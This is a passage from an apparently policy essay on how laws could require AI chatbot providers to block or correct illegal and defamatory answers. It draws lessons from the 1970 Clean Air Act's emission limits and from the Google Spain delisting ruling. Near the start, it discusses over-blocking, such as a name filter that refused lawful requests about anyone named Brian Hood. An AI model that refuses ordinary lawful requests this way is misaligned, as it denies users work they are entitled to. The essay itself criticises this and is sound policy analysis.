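But the provider's revenue may be a poor measure of what the feature is worth. If lawful users value it at 3 million euros a month, dropping it does more harm than good, and the provider has little reason to consider their loss. Strict liability likewise encourages over-blocking, because a provider pays for each illegal answer it lets through but usually owes nothing for the lawful answers it withholds. OpenAI's filter on the name Brian Hood did little harm to OpenAI but hindered users who wanted to write about any Brian Hood. A law can reduce this problem by also limiting wrongful refusals, as China's standard does with its 5% ceiling.

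Another objection concerns small developers. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) republishes a statement by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The EFF opposes a bill that would make developers list the registered copyrighted works in their training data. The bill would cover anyone who makes a generative model available to Californians, with exemptions for universities and government bodies. But the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list to check against, and some owners register software without revealing the code. The EFF expects large companies to hire compliance teams and some smaller developers to give up.

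The bill concerns disclosure, but the argument about fixed costs also applies to correction. A company with a billion users can pay for lawyers and thousands of test runs after each update, while a volunteer who adapts an open model cannot. But a false accusation from a small service can do as much damage as one from a large service. It makes more sense to reduce small providers' paperwork than to excuse them from blocking a false claim once someone reports it.

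### What Congress demanded of carmakers

A strict standard may also force companies to develop technology they otherwise would not have. The classic example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970. Under the 1965 law it replaced, the government could set only emission limits that were feasible with existing technology, as the D.C. Circuit recounted in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). Progress was slow, and in 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, accusing them of conspiring to delay emission controls.

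In January of that year, Chrysler's director of emission control had presented a paper called "We've done the job—What's next?" He estimated that developing further controls would cost $10 billion and questioned whether exhaust was much of a health problem, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (2016).

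Congress required cars of the 1975 model year to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than the 1970 limits allowed. *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (National Research Council, 2006) reports that Senator Edmund Muskie, the law's chief sponsor, accepted that this might mean asking companies to do what "seems to be impossible at the present time".

The Act also had what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the limits for one year, but only if four conditions held:

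- The suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health.
- The company had made all good-faith efforts to comply.
- The company had shown that the necessary technology was not available in time.
- A study by the National Academy of Sciences, and other information the EPA had, did not indicate otherwise.

Five manufacturers applied in 1972. The EPA had data on 500 test vehicles, but only one car had met both limits, and none had been driven the required 50,000 miles. The agency estimated how emissions would rise as the cars aged, made several other adjustments and concluded that the companies had not proved their case. The Academy's more cautious report found that the technology was not yet available, but that larger manufacturers might succeed under certain conditions, such as replacing the catalysts during a car's life.

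Four of the companies argued in court that "available" meant available at the time of the application. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument and allowed the EPA to count improvements that engineers could make before production. But it sent the decision back because it wanted better support for the agency's forecast.

In April 1973, the EPA granted the extra year while every carmaker still insisted the technology wasn't ready. It also set interim limits strict enough to require catalytic converters, devices that clean the exhaust chemically, on new passenger cars in California. The state accounted for about a tenth of US car sales, so manufacturers could learn to make converters without risking their whole production (Senate Committee on Public Works, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension*, 1973).

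Catalytic converters then spread quickly. According to the National Research Council, no 1974 models had one, about 81% of 1975 models had the first type, and by 1980 all new cars had catalysts.

Carmakers took longer to meet the limits themselves. *Auto Emissions* (Holden, 1975) reported that they sought another suspension in 1975, this time for 1977 models. The hearings showed that converters produced enough sulfuric acid to pose a possible health risk, according to the White House (1975). Congress set a new schedule in 1977, and new cars first met the amended standards in 1981, according to the EPA. Congress had originally wanted a nitrogen oxide limit of 0.4 grams per mile by 1976 but settled for 1 gram by 1981.

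The law therefore forced the invention into use, though about six years late and with one limit relaxed. Cars are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, mostly because of the catalytic converter, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*. The earlier rule tied to feasibility had achieved much less.

Some of the credit belongs to Congress and the EPA, which set a limit and a test procedure but left the method to the companies. Honda and Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda cars, planned engines that would reduce emissions without converters. The carmakers also needed the oil companies to supply unleaded fuel, because lead in petrol ruins the catalyst.

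Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compare the emission limits with a 1969 federal airbag mandate and argue that how regulators implement such rules also strongly affects what companies develop. Airbags did not become compulsory in all new American cars until the late 1990s. Hudson, in *Regulator credibility*, cites Gerard and Lave's suggestion that Chrysler may have held back on research because it doubted that regulators would enforce the 1970 Act, while General Motors and Ford invested heavily.

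### Why models are not like exhaust pipes

Congress never required zero emissions from cars, and its original limit for 1975 allowed 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. A provider that made its chatbot's illegal answers 99% rarer would match what carmakers achieved in half a century, but it would still breach a law that forbids every illegal answer. A law closer to the emissions limit would require providers to cut their measured rate of illegal answers by 90%.

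Such a law would need a test as good as the emissions test for cars, and none exists yet. A laboratory can measure how much carbon monoxide a car emits on a standard drive, but people disagree about which chatbot answers are illegal, and users keep finding new ways to ask for them. Car tests aren't foolproof either. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Regulators therefore also test cars that people already drive, and they can order a recall at the manufacturer's expense. They could also test a chatbot after its release, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded.

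Another difference is whether a prototype exists. The National Research Council counts a standard as technology-forcing only if someone has already shown, at least in an experiment or pilot, that it is feasible. Congress could point to something that nearly worked, and in 1972 one car met the limits. Providers already have working filters, so a law could reasonably force them to build better ones. But a legislature that required them to remove a web page completely from a large language model without retraining it would be relying on a method that nobody has demonstrated.

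### The lesson of Google Spain

European law on search engines avoided this bet by accepting the suppression of links. Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer, objected that a Google search for his name returned links to 1998 newspaper notices about an auction of his property to pay debts. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine may have to remove such links from the results for a person's name, even if the newspaper can lawfully keep the page online. Google set up a form for removal requests within weeks.

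The Court did not require Google to make the information disappear. A reader could still find the notices in the newspaper's archive or through a search that did not use the name. In the 2019 ruling that Bogen and colleagues discuss, the Court required Google to delist links only on the versions of its search engine for EU countries, not worldwide. This limited duty has proved workable, but it has left Google to make most of the decisions. By its own figures, Google refused to delist more than half of the links that people asked it to remove in the first five years.

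The comparison with chatbots has limits. Google can remove one link from the results for a name and leave the others, but a chatbot's name filter cannot be that selective. Delisting also leaves information available by other routes, which made sense for Costeja's notices because they were true and might still interest a historian. The murder story about Holmen is false, so nobody has a legitimate interest in getting it by asking about a father from Trondheim rather than using his name. A chatbot provider therefore has to suppress the information across more questions than a search engine does, and with a less precise tool.

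### Five ways to write the duty

Legislatures have tried several ways of making the duty achievable. Each gives the provider some room, which it can misuse.

| Solution | Example | Main advantage | Likely misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility clause | The EU's marking rule for AI-generated content | The duty can grow with the technology | The provider calls something impossible without having tried it |
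| Duty of effort with documented measures | The Council's June 2026 draft on sensitive data | A regulator can check what the provider did | The provider keeps excellent records of weak measures |
| Tolerated failure rate | China's 90% pass mark | The provider knows when it has passed | The provider neglects rare failures that badly hurt a few people |
| Suppression as a substitute for removal | The EU's proposed exception for sensitive data | Providers already have the tools | The provider never removes the data, even from its next training run |
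| Blocking first, retraining later | Article 14 of China's Interim Measures, on its most natural reading | The order matches the time each remedy takes | The provider treats the temporary block as the final correction |

Bogen and colleagues favour requiring providers to make "reasonable best efforts", and advise judges and policymakers to decide what that means in each area of law. For example, a regulator might expect a company to remove particular training data and suppress related output, but would not seek a massive fine if something similar still appeared after the company had done so.

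Bogen and colleagues also warn against expecting a model that can do "everything but X", a problem they think goes beyond the weaknesses of current methods. An ordinary computer can run almost any program, including one that infringes copyright, and nobody has found a simple way to prevent only the illegal uses without making the computer less useful for other things. The computer scientist Ed Felten calls the belief that such a way exists the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". Bogen and colleagues think a language model has the same problem, because its ability to generalise also lets it reproduce what a developer tried to remove.

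This is a sound argument against demanding perfect results, but it doesn't establish how much effort is reasonable. Bogen and colleagues also don't expect unlearning to improve significantly soon. They may be right, but in 1969 Chrysler's director of emission control was just as doubtful about cutting emissions further, and a law based on his forecast would have left cars much dirtier.

Critics of feasibility clauses fear that providers will set their own standard. A provider knows its system better than any regulator, chooses which remedies to research and can keep unwelcome results private. If no large provider looks for a better method, the state of the art does not advance and all of them still comply. The 1965 Act had this weakness, and the lawsuit over the alleged conspiracy shows that the government took the danger seriously.

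The 1970 exemption for carmakers is a better model for a feasibility clause. A carmaker had to prove that it could not comply, an independent body studied the same question, and the exemption ended after a year. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the EPA also carried out its own technical assessments and held hearings. Under a similar clause for AI, a provider that said it could not correct an answer would have to show what it had tried, let outside researchers test the claim on the system, and apply again when the exemption ran out. This would still not be foolproof, since Congress and the EPA repeatedly postponed the car limits.

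A regulator can reasonably be stricter with a chatbot feature than the EPA was with cars. In 1973, the court feared that wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one, because car production supported a large share of American jobs. Switching off image editing for a month would annoy users and cost the provider money, but it would not put factory workers out of work.

The same history offers a precedent for tolerating some failures, since California required only 90% of the cars leaving the production line to meet its standard. An average works well for air pollution because everyone breathes the mixture, but it works badly for defamation, where a single false story can do all its damage to one person. A law that sets a pass mark should therefore also give that person a right to have the reported claim blocked, however well the model does on the test.

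If someone objects to the use of their data in training, and not only to what the chatbot tells others, a law could require the provider to suppress the data at once and leave it out of the next model it trains from scratch. The law could give the provider a few days to block a reported answer, about a month to test a more precise correction, and until the next full training run to exclude the data. The provider should also have to replace a crude block, such as a filter on someone's name, once the more precise correction works.

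A duty of result is easiest to justify when the harm is grave and lawful users would lose little if the provider withdrew the feature. Sexual images of children are the clearest example, and a law can reasonably require a provider to switch off an image generator that it cannot stop from making them. A duty never to misstate a fact about a person would be much harder to justify, because a provider could comply only by making its chatbot refuse a vast number of ordinary questions.
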